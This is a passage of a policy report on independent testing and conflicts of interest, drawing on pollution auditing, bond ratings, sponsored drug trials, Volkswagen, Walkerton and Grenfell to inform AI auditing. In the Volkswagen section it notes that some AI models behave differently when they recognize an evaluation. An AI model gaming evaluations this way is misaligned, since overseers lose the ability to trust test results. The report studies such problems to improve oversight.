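*China's War on Pollution*, by Greenstone, He and colleagues, reports that actual pollution did fall later. National levels of PM2.5, the finer particles, dropped by about 40% in the five years after 2013, and satellite data show similar declines. But China was fighting pollution in many other ways during those years, and no group of cities kept the old monitoring system throughout, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from honest data. A randomised trial could help with that, and IGC's *Empowering environmental governance with satellite data* describes a pilot for one, which evaluates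 whether public and private notices about pollution prompt regulators to act.

### Who pays for a bond rating

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid the American rating agencies for these grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, Moody's depended on fees from the companies it graded, while S&P, its main rival, did not.

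In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's grades rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a good grade.

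In a 2011 summary covering bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category. That is small, but it lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Both agencies graded the same bonds, so a general change in the economy can't easily explain why S&P's grades caught up with Moody's. But the comparison can't show which agency's grades were right, because Moody's was already charging issuers and so wasn't an impartial benchmark. The closest equivalent to a back-check is whether the borrower later defaults.

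Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, came to a much more favourable conclusion about issuer-paid ratings. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings from agencies that investors paid. Higher grades from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher profits. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency private information about the issuer's finances, and that the higher grades reflected this information.

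Both findings may be correct, if S&P had been too harsh on companies it knew too little about. Jiang and his co-authors see higher grades for risky bonds and bonds from lucrative clients as a sign of favouritism, but private information may be most useful for rating those same bonds. The case for bias is clearly weaker here than in Gujarat or China.

Later evidence is also divided. In a Federal Reserve Board paper on about 2,000 rating changes, Covitz tested whether conflicts of interest or concern for reputation better explained the agencies' behaviour, and found little sign that the conflicts mattered much. A study summarised by the Review of Finance found that agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to the types of bond that earned them the most revenue at the time. The dispute continued in 2025, when *Credit Rating Inflation* returned to it.

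Going back to investor payment would not guarantee honest grades. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings shifted with the financial position of the investor they were working for, although the bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want such bonds but have to hold more capital against them if the rating is low, so they too can profit from a generous grade. Gujarat's central pool avoided this problem because the fee didn't come from anyone who wanted a particular answer.

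### How far this applies to AI

These studies change who chooses the tester, who pays or who controls the data, but none randomises the closure of a public laboratory or takes away a government's ability to test. Gujarat had plenty of capacity. More auditors applied than the scheme needed, engineering colleges could check their work, and the board had cut off power or water to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. A government without any of these could not have run the reform. The trial is strong evidence that competent testers misreport when their clients hire them, but only weak evidence of what happens when the competent testers are gone.

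If Bonsall is right, bond rating agencies learned more once they worked for the companies they graded. Independent testers may therefore learn less, and the loss could be larger in AI, where testers need information that only the developer has. A government that assigned testers to developers would have to secure that information some other way, probably by law.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. Two teams that sample the same drain a few days apart with standard equipment should roughly agree, so a persistent gap in one direction suggests false reporting. Two honest teams testing the same AI model may disagree because they used different test formats or one was more skilled. Paying AI testers to match the back-check, as Gujarat did with its auditors, could even discourage them from looking for dangers the checker is unlikely to find.

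One proposal for AI is a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers, copying the easiest part of the Gujarat package. A checker could also rerun the recorded prompts from an AI test on the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings, and compare the number of runs in the logs with the number in the report. These checks would expose invented or selectively reported results, which were the main problem in both Gujarat and China, but not a weak test that was run honestly.

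## Industry-funded results compared with independent ones

Gujarat's auditors and China's city officials misreported simple measurements, and a second reading showed this. In product safety, firms and independent scientists often study the same question, so researchers can compare their results. This comparison is harder because two honest studies can differ in product, dose or method as well as in funding.

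### Drug and device studies

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. They gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

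Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers had usable figures on side effects, too few to show a difference.

Reviewers usually grade a trial with a checklist. Industry-sponsored studies scored as well as others on random assignment, patient dropout and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane's reviewers judged that standard checklists could not explain the bias, so an official who grades sponsored trials carefully may still give a misleading one a top score.

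*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of the most-cited trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures don't prove that sponsorship changed any results. Some of the gap could come from the choice of drugs, since a company that drops weak drugs early could reach a high success rate honestly.

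Food research has the same problem. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding had an unfavorable result, while seven of the other 19 did. But both groups could be reporting the truth, because a juice company may prefer to study vitamins while a public health researcher studies weight gain.

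### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies fund trials of better antidepressants and antipsychotics and test them against weaker competitors. She removed both explanations for favorable results in industry-funded trials by comparing trials in which different funders had tested the same pair of drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

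Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to what it was tested against, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. Sponsored trials tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when a favorable result due to chance might have helped it win approval, but accounting for the drug's age reduced the sponsorship effect by less than a fifth.

Oostrom found little sign that companies rigged the trials themselves. Differences in dose, length, size and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, although the estimate is uncertain enough to allow for 45%, and she could not observe every feature of a trial. Publication mattered much more, because sponsored trials with weak results were less likely to be published. Reporting only the one test passed out of ten is misleading for the same reason.

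Her data contained results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials stayed hidden for every one she found, adding them back would remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect. That estimate is rough, because she had only 77 unpublished trials and assumed the rest resembled them. If it is approximately right, a regulator that can demand the results of every trial, published or not, could correct most of the bias without running its own trials.

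Comparisons across medicine find a smaller effect. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials, which were compared with similar trials of the same treatment. Overall, commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 5%, though this could be due to chance. In studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial, not just who paid, the exaggeration was 12% (plausible range 3% to 21%).

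A larger project has since assembled 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, uses about a fifth of the data to give a preliminary estimate that commercially funded trials exaggerate intervention effects by 10%. More than a third of the 4,936 trials did not report who had funded them.

The effect may be larger in psychiatry because doctors score patients' behavior on a scale, which leaves more room for judgment than a blood test does. Companies' tendency to fund trials of more promising products explains some of the gap in the cruder comparisons, but it can't explain Oostrom's result, because the drugs were the same.

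### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and can linings, can act like the hormone estrogen. Scientists disagree about whether the low doses people absorb from food are harmful.

In 2005 the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported effects. None of the 11 industry-funded studies did, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

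In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) responded to a report from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis that had called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak". They objected that the American Plastics Council had paid for the report, that it covered only 19 of the many available studies, and that it came out two and a half years after it was written.

The split has innocent explanations too. University scientists often look for new effects in small experiments, and an experiment that finds nothing is harder to publish, so 94 out of 104 may overstate how often BPA has an effect. Industry laboratories mostly ran the standard tests that regulators ask for, which may miss subtler changes. Vom Saal, quoted in *The Toxic Origins of Disease*, gave the harsher explanation that the industry had hired "people who had no idea how to do the work" to repeat his group's experiments.

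Rochelle Tyl, who directed several of the industry's main studies at the contract research organization RTI International, defended them. Critics had argued that regulators should not select studies according to whether they followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), official rules for running and recording safety tests. In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, Tyl (2009) replied that the critics had ignored the different roles of exploratory research and standardized tests. Regulators do need a way to tell well-supported findings from preliminary ones, but a standardized test can only find the effects it was designed to measure.

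According to *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, the European Food Safety Authority based its 2007 and 2015 safety limits for bisphenol A on two of her studies. In those studies, 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day was the highest dose that left the animals' body and organ weights unchanged. In 2023 the authority cut its limit by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of changes in the immune cells of mice. The argument continued, and in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) called for criteria for choosing the studies behind such limits.

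Money probably explains only part of the difference between industry-funded and independent results. *Consortium-Based Science* (Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues, 2012) described a US government effort to study BPA jointly with university researchers. In the effort's main experiment, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory raised and dosed rats under GLP and shared animals and tissue with university teams. The FDA's scientists saw minimal effects, while several university teams reported changes at the lowest dose. Neither group worked for the plastics industry, so method and training must account for some of the disagreement.

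### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Regulators trust studies done under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules because of what happened before the rules existed. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was among the largest contract laboratories in the United States. It tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for their manufacturers, who sent its reports to the government as proof of safety.

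In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of a laboratory's rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen. Inspectors visited the laboratory and compared its reports with the original records. Some animals recorded as dead were later recorded as alive, and others had decomposed before anyone could examine their tissue. American and Canadian officials then spent years auditing the laboratory's pesticide studies and judged most of the important ones invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the laboratory's former managers of fraud.

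The FDA found the invented data without repeating any experiments. It needed someone who knew what a real rat study looks like and the legal power to see the laboratory's notebooks. A regulator without its own laboratory can catch invented data in the same way if it still employs people with that knowledge. Before 1976, however, officials had accepted the finished reports for years.

The FDA issued its good laboratory practice (GLP) rules in 1978, and the EPA issued its own in 1983. The rules require a laboratory to write its plan before the study starts, name one scientist as responsible and keep its equipment calibrated. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, checks the work. The laboratory must also keep its raw data and specimens and let government inspectors examine them.

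Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules make it much harder to fabricate data, because they ensure that an inspector can trace a reported number back to an animal and a date. But they don't require the sponsor to ask a useful question. Critics of the early BPA work complained that one of Tyl's studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to estrogen. A laboratory can test an insensitive animal, find no effect and still comply fully with GLP. The sponsor can also choose the doses, the length of the study and the organs to examine, except where an official test guideline fixes them.

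### Volkswagen

Official guidelines that fix every detail of a test have a different weakness, which is that the manufacturer knows in advance exactly what the test will involve. To certify a diesel car in the United States, testers drive it on a dynamometer through a published schedule of speeds called FTP-75. The emissions they measure include nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

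Volkswagen wrote software that recognized emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that on-road NOx emissions were up to 40 times the standard. Some AI models likewise behave differently when they recognize an evaluation.

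The people who exposed this weren't looking for fraud. European researchers had already measured high NOx emissions on the road when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University. One of those engineers, Thiruvengadam (2019), writes in a timeline that the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesels sold in America were cleaner. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the university's award at about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget it had proposed.

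In spring 2013 the engineers put portable instruments in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove the cars on highways, in cities and up and down hills in California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, also ran the two Volkswagens through the certification schedule in its own laboratory. The table gives the results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

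| Car | NOx in CARB's laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea treatment | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car with urea treatment | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

A government laboratory had repeated the official test on both Volkswagens, honestly and competently, and both had passed. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the pollution was still there when the second team arrived. The Volkswagens lowered their emissions during the official test, so repeating that test would have produced the same false result.

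Ordinary driving differs from the laboratory schedule, and steep hills alone pushed the third car far over the limit. But that car stayed within the limit on the other routes, while the Volkswagens did not. The engines were also already warm on the road, which should have made them cleaner than in a laboratory test with a cold start. Thompson and colleagues found no fault codes in any of the cars. They warned against generalizing about diesels from three vehicles and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

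It took regulators to turn the university's measurements into a case, because only they could keep Volkswagen's cars off the market. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but CARB tested repaired cars the next spring and found that they still emitted too much. CARB and EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the software.

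The agencies also found violations that the university had not looked for. CARB told manufacturers that it would add procedures to its diesel tests, and EPA announced extra checks for such software, in a statement reprinted by The Auto Channel as *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). By November the new tests had produced evidence of similar software in larger 3.0-liter engines, including those of a Porsche and several Audis, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*. Less than three weeks later, company officials admitted that the problem affected every 3.0-liter diesel since the 2009 model year, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

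Hebert (2015), the CARB official in charge of emissions compliance, wrote to Volkswagen that the extra screening required "substantial resources" and offered to consider any information that would reduce what was needed. An agency with a smaller laboratory might have stopped testing after the first engine.

Both agencies had been running laboratories the whole time the cars were on sale, starting with the 2009 model year. Their testing capacity was of little use against Volkswagen's fraud until someone measured a car in a way the company had not prepared for.

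Regulators had similar warnings from road measurements in Europe. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips in total. Third parties supplied the European data, and all but one of them were stakeholders in the European Commission group revising the test rules, so people close to the rulemaking had evidence from the road before the scandal broke.

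ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* reports compare official carbon dioxide figures for European cars with emissions based on the fuel drivers actually used. Real emissions exceeded the official figures by a gradually widening margin, from about 9% for cars from 2001 to about 42% for cars from 2015. Much of this gap required no illegal software, because the old European test let manufacturers prepare the car and choose favorable conditions within generous tolerances. The official figures could accurately record properly conducted tests and still become less useful to buyers each year for predicting how much fuel a car would burn.

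## Ontario's closed water laboratories and the Walkerton outbreak

The agencies that exposed Volkswagen still had their own laboratories, but Ontario's government had stopped routinely testing its towns' drinking water nearly four years before bacteria got into the supply of Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 people, in May 2000. In *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, O'Connor (2002) found that seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, took evidence from cabinet ministers and from the men who filled the sample bottles, so readers can follow one set of test results and see where they stopped being passed on.

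A private laboratory tested Walkerton's water, found the contamination and reported it the day after the samples arrived, but only to the utility that had paid for the test. After closing its own laboratories, Ontario could still get correct test results, but it no longer had a dependable way to get warnings of contamination to the doctor who could alert the town.

### How the province left testing

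In the early 1990s, Ontario's environment ministry tested town water for bacteria free of charge in four laboratories, and its health ministry did the same in 13. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* reports that the environment ministry began charging in January 1993, during a drive to cut spending, and that the fees let private laboratories compete. Sixteen months later, only Sudbury had switched. The health ministry's laboratories kept testing for free, including the one in Palmerston that Walkerton used.

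Private laboratories then complained that the government was competing with them. In June 1994 Bern Schnyder, who ran the environment ministry's laboratory branch, suggested giving up some or all of the routine work. He added that the ministry would need more staff to "support, regulate, monitor and accredit" the laboratories that took over. A year later a senior colleague, Peter Victor, recommended withdrawing over two to three years and warned that doing so much faster could seriously disrupt the quality and availability of testing.

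The government that won the election of June 1995 cut that period to six months, then four, then two. Towns learned on 15 May 1996 that the environment ministry would stop testing their drinking water on 13 July. The ministry closed its three regional laboratories and ended routine drinking water tests at its central laboratory in Toronto. The health ministry stopped its tests in September. Nobody had asked Richard Schabas, the province's chief medical officer of health, whether the government should stop testing.

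The cabinet approved the cuts based on a plan that warned of increased risks to public health and the environment. The premier later testified that he had understood the risks to be "manageable", but nobody had assessed what could go wrong when private firms took over the water tests. Officials did ask some private laboratories about capacity, and the laboratories said they could quickly quadruple it. Capacity proved sufficient, and Schnyder told the inquiry that he knew of no backlogs.

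### A reporting duty that was only a guideline

Under the Ontario Drinking Water Objectives, a provincial guideline, any laboratory that found signs of unsafe water was supposed to notify the environment ministry's local office. The office was then supposed to tell the medical officer of health, the doctor responsible for public health in the area, who could advise residents to boil their water. The inquiry thought a guideline was acceptable when government laboratories did the routine tests, but it was not legally binding on private laboratories.

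Some private laboratories had never heard of the guideline. Others decided not to follow it because they believed only a law could override their duty of confidentiality to a client. Accreditation strengthened this objection because ISO Guide 25, the international laboratory standard at the time, required laboratories to protect clients' confidential information. Lakefield Research, an accredited laboratory, took this to mean that it could not report bad results to anyone but the client.

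Ontario already had a better rule for medical laboratories, which it licensed. A regulation gave them 24 hours to tell the medical officer of health when a patient's sample showed a disease on an official list. Private laboratories had no such duty when they found dangerous bacteria in drinking water. The health ministry's laboratory branch knew the medical rule well, but nobody there suggested it as a model for water.

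Ontario also did not require water laboratories to be accredited, or even to have a scientist on staff. The private laboratories' association had been asking for mandatory accreditation since at least 1992, because it believed that price competition was driving some firms to skimp on quality checks. The environment ministry worried that the cost, as much as $15,000 in the first year, would ruin small laboratories, but by September 1995 a scheme for them cost less than $5,000 a year. In 1994 the ministry had begun to require accreditation for its own contract work, because private laboratories' data were "not uniformly acceptable for Ministry use", but it did not tell towns to do the same.

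Schnyder believed that Victor would have made accreditation compulsory if the withdrawal had taken two or three years. A new regulation needed at least one or two years to pass government review, but the final timetable allowed two months. Victor also told Schnyder that the government did not want more regulations.

### The warnings

Even before the laboratories closed, reports of unsafe water were not always reaching local health units. In November 1995 Chuck Le Ber, a health ministry official, asked all 42 units whether they were being told about unsafe town water. Of the 21 that answered, only six said the environment ministry was notifying them, as the guideline required. Nobody repeated the survey after 1996.

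In January 1997 John Tooley, a supervisor in a local office of the environment ministry, wrote to a ministry lawyer that he could "almost guarantee" that private laboratories did not report bad results in the vast majority of cases. The number of poor and unsafe results reaching the ministry, he wrote, had "dropped dramatically since our labs do not do the analyses". Anyone who looked only at that number would have thought the water was improving. In Gujarat, honest auditing had the opposite effect, making factories look more polluting on paper even though they were cleaner.

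The lawyer, Stella Couban, listed a new regulation among the options but doubted that it was "even a starter" with a government that wanted fewer regulations. Two months later, the ministry office responsible for Walkerton checked four private laboratories and found that two were not reporting. The office took no action and did not tell its superiors.

In July 1997 Ian Gray, a district manager, learned that laboratories in Simcoe County were not reporting bad results, and wrote to all seven asking them to fax such results to the health unit. None replied, but the letter led Lakefield to start notifying the ministry. Gray did not ask the health units in the rest of his district, which included Walkerton, whether they had the same problem.

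Le Ber and Schabas then took what the inquiry called the highly unusual step of persuading the health minister, Jim Wilson, to write to the environment minister, Norman Sterling. In his letter of 20 August 1997, Wilson asked for a change in the law, or at least an assurance that medical officers would hear about unsafe water immediately. Sterling replied in November that the move to private laboratories would not affect the reporting procedure and that the guideline already set out that procedure clearly. He later testified that he had not read the guideline at the time.

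Sterling suggested that Wilson take the matter to a committee on drinking water. In June 1998 a subcommittee drafted a revision to the guideline. Under the draft, the laboratory would report adverse results only to the owner of the waterworks, who would then tell the medical officer. This would have formalized the arrangement that failed in Walkerton two years later. The environment ministry delayed the revision for unrelated reasons, and the guideline did not change until after the outbreak.

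### One set of samples in May 2000

For three and a half years, Walkerton used a private laboratory, G.A.P. EnviroMicrobial Services, that followed the reporting guideline although no law required it to. Garry Palmateer, a microbiologist who had worked for the environment ministry from 1974 until his regional laboratory closed in 1996, founded the firm. It was accredited for the bacterial tests. In April 2000 it stopped routine water testing because of pressure to cut costs.

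Walkerton's utility began using A&L Canada Laboratories, a mainly agricultural laboratory that had tested drinking water for bacteria only since January. A&L had no microbiologist and no accreditation for these tests, and Walkerton's was the first public utility to use A&L for bacterial testing.

According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000*, heavy rain fell from 8 to 12 May, and contaminated water began entering the system through a shallow well on about 12 May. A daily check of the chlorine remaining in the treated water should have revealed the contamination, because if none remains, contaminants have probably used it up. On 13 and 14 May the foreman, Frank Koebel, wrote down an invented figure instead of measuring, as the utility's staff had done on most days for more than 20 years.

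Staff took the weekly samples on Monday 15 May and put false labels on some of the bottles. Stan Koebel, Frank's brother and the utility's general manager, sent the samples to A&L, which received them on Tuesday.

On Wednesday 17 May A&L's laboratory manager, Robert Deakin, telephoned Stan Koebel with the results and later faxed him the report. Three samples from the town's system contained *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, and one had more than 200 colonies per 100 millilitres, when the acceptable number is zero. Three samples from a water main under construction had also failed. Deakin did not know about the guideline, and he testified that he would have told only his client even if he had known about it.

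By Thursday two children with severe stomach illness were in hospital and about 20 pupils were absent from one school. The utility told residents who called that the water was fine. On Friday two officials from the local health unit separately asked Stan Koebel about the water. He said he thought it was okay and did not mention the results. The officials believed this kind of illness usually came from food, so they kept looking for a meal the patients had in common. Koebel began flushing the pipes and adding chlorine.

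On Saturday a hospital laboratory found signs of *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can kill, in one child's sample. The same day a second private laboratory, MDS, found *E. coli* in new samples from the construction site. MDS normally reported bad drinking water results to the health unit and the ministry, but the paperwork did not show that these samples came from a town's system. A worker at the utility also called the environment ministry's emergency line anonymously to report that tests had failed. When an official phoned Stan Koebel to ask about failed tests, he admitted only to "the odd one".

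The health unit advised residents to boil their water at about 1:30 p.m. on Sunday 21 May, after the hospital had confirmed the strain but before any health unit official had seen a water test. Only 44% of the residents who answered a later survey had heard of the advisory that day.

An environment ministry officer obtained A&L's report on Monday and read it that evening. He did not pass it on, because he thought the advisory had removed the urgency. The health unit worked out the source itself that night by mapping patients' addresses, which were spread across the whole area that the waterworks served. On Tuesday morning it also learned that its own samples, which an official had driven to a health ministry laboratory late on Sunday, contained *E. coli*. Stan Koebel did not tell the health unit that his own samples had failed until then, six days after the fax.

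### What an earlier warning would have changed

The Walkerton Inquiry concluded that if A&L had reported its test results to the authorities on 17 May, the health unit would have issued its advisory by 19 May at the latest, two days earlier than it did. That would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, but it would have been very unlikely to prevent any of the deaths. With both the test results and the first reports of illness, the health unit might have acted on 18 May, which would probably have prevented 400 to 500 illnesses and possibly one death. The others who died all had symptoms before 21 May, so they had most likely been infected before 18 May.

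Under the inquiry's main estimate, the missing report accounts for 13% to 17% of the illnesses. Residents had been drinking contaminated water for about three days before anyone took a sample, and the laboratory needed another day to grow the bacteria. A notification rule could have shortened only the delay after the laboratory had its results.

An honest answer from Stan Koebel would have prevented about as much illness as the rule. In the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*, O'Connor estimated that disclosing the results would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. The two estimates cover largely the same people, so they should not be added. If chlorine had actually been measured on 13 May, the reading would very likely have exposed the problem four days before the laboratory did.

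The operators were dishonest as well as negligent. Another well pumped unchlorinated water into the town for several days in May while a new chlorinator sat uninstalled. After the outbreak began, Frank Koebel rewrote that well's records on his brother's instructions and destroyed the originals. Both men worked for a public utility, so public ownership did not guarantee honest data, just as it had not in the Chinese cities that measured their own air. Sending results straight to a medical officer is meant to protect residents from an operator who makes a mistake or lies.

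### Whether leaving testing was to blame

*Factors that led to the Walkerton tragedy*, an academic conference abstract, lists "the recent privatization of municipal water testing" among the things that contributed to the crisis. The Pointer's *How the PC government was going to end private drinking water testing in Ontario* goes further and says that the inquiry blamed the privatisation of the water supply itself, but the waterworks stayed in public hands throughout.

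Private laboratories objected even to the narrower claim. In its *Submission to Part II of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2001), the Canadian Council of Independent Laboratories pointed out that Ontario had closed its regional laboratories, whereas Britain had sold its Building Research Establishment. The council argued that accredited private laboratories did routine tests at least as well as public ones, and that its predecessor had campaigned for compulsory accreditation for years. The council's members make their living from selling tests, but the inquiry's own evidence supports its account of the campaign, and A&L's results were accurate even without accreditation.

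The Energy Probe Research Foundation's *Written Submissions Regarding Part I of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2001) raised a second objection, that the reporting gap existed before 1996. Le Ber agreed under questioning that the problem predated privatisation. The foundation had a reason to defend privatisation, because it wanted private companies to run the waterworks as well. Still, it cited evidence against blaming the closures alone. In 1995, while public laboratories were still testing Walkerton's water, *E. coli* turned up in it and inspectors found faults in the chlorination, yet the province issued no orders. An inspection in 1998 found that the utility was taking too few samples and not monitoring chlorine, and again nobody forced it to improve.

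But the argument about timing is only partly right, because the closures made an already unreliable notification system much worse. Le Ber's survey mainly covered the second step of the procedure, in which the ministry's local office notified the medical officer. Tooley's message concerned the first step, in which the laboratory notified the ministry, and he saw that step fail after the ministry's own laboratories withdrew.

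The Walkerton Inquiry called the decision to stop testing water a policy choice that the government was entitled to make, and declined to judge it. It faulted the government for stopping without a regulation that required private laboratories to report unsafe results directly to the authorities. Schabas had taken a similar view, that there was nothing wrong with privatisation as long as the safeguards came with it.

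That distinction is sound in principle, but the two decisions were hard to separate in practice. The government that wanted to stop testing quickly also disliked new regulations, and two months was too short for the long review that any regulation needed. Officials also planned the withdrawal as if laboratories only produced test results. The public laboratories had also warned the authorities about unsafe water, though no law required them to, and no contract included this task when they left. A government can check whether private firms are able to run the tests, as Ontario roughly did, and still overlook a task of this kind. In Walkerton, G.A.P. continued the warnings for a while because a man from the old system ran the firm, but they stopped when he could no longer compete on price.

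### The rules that followed, and the laboratories since

Ontario passed Regulation 459/00 in August 2000, three months after the outbreak. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of Laboratories* says the regulation requires a laboratory to notify the environment ministry, the medical officer of health and the waterworks of any adverse result. The regulation also requires accreditation for specified drinking water tests, which only certified analysts may carry out. The private laboratories' council said the change went quickly and well.

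The notification rule would have helped Walkerton, but the inquiry found that the lack of an accreditation rule had made no difference there. The accreditation bodies had approved A&L for other kinds of test, and their auditors had checked its confidentiality policy and found that it met the standard. Accredited laboratories do seem to test better, and other industries also rely on accreditation. *An Overview of Drinking Water Testing Laboratories in Ontario* (Pagel, 2002) cites a comparison of 528 results in which accredited laboratories scored higher on all five of the tests examined. However, the accreditation bodies and the private laboratories' council supplied those data, and the laboratories that chose accreditation may already have been better.

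In the second part of its report, the inquiry recommended accreditation for every kind of drinking water test and publication of the accreditation audits. It also recommended that the ministry license laboratories and inspect them, sometimes without notice, because accreditation shows that a laboratory can do a test but not that it knows and obeys the law. It said commercial confidentiality should not override the public interest. The inquiry saw no safety reason to return routine testing to public laboratories, as long as someone supervised the private ones.

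The inquiry wanted the ministry to keep a laboratory for its own regulatory work, since "an effective inspector must have a solid understanding of what is being inspected". Several parties had told the inquiry that the remaining laboratory's expertise and equipment had been getting worse for 10 to 15 years. Pagel, who had worked in the ministry's laboratory and later headed a private one, agreed that the public laboratory should develop new methods and support the regulator, but thought it should leave high-volume routine testing to private firms.

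Ontario's public health laboratories still test water from private wells for free, and more than three million residents rely on such wells. In 2017 Public Health Ontario, the agency that now runs the laboratories, drew up a plan with the health ministry to close six of the 11 and gradually stop the well tests. The closures would have saved an estimated $6 million. An audit published in 2023 found that three of the laboratories forwarded 80% to 91% of the samples they received because they lacked the capacity or expertise to test them. The auditor general recommended that the agency update the plan and carry it out within a year.

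According to The Pointer, hardly anyone noticed the audit's section on wells until a supervisor at a local water protection body read it. Her committee wrote to the government that fees would discourage people from testing, and most of the province's other committees backed it. In April 2024 the health minister, Sylvia Jones, told the legislature that no changes to well testing were planned. In mid-2024 all 11 laboratories were still open.

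## The privatised Building Research Establishment and the Grenfell Tower fire

In 1997 the British government sold the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a public laboratory that tested building products and investigated fires. The government could still hire its scientists. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside walls of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment had covered the concrete tower with combustible insulation and cladding panels.

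In the public inquiry's final report, Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024) blamed the fire on dishonest manufacturers, careless certifiers, decades of government failure and BRE. They also described two separate problems that followed BRE's privatisation: the government bought less advice than it needed, and BRE grew too close to the manufacturers who paid for its tests.

### Who paid BRE

The government founded BRE in 1921 to research and test construction methods and products. After privatisation, the housing department, which was responsible for building rules, paid for BRE's advice under separate contracts for research, investigations and reports. Manufacturers paid BRE to test their products, and a council, the police and the London Fire Brigade hired it to investigate particular fires. A charitable trust has owned BRE since 2002, but BRE still needed paying clients.

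For many years, BRE was the only organisation in Britain that could run BS 8414, the full-scale fire test for outside walls, according to an extract from the inquiry's report in The Construction Index, a trade news site. BRE had also developed the test, published the criteria for passing it and drafted changes to the government's fire safety guidance. One of its employees, Brian Martin, worked half-time in the department for nine years before becoming a full-time official there in 2008.

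The department had no scientific advice of its own on fire safety, so officials had nobody else to tell them if BRE made a mistake or left something out.

### Fifteen minutes for each fire

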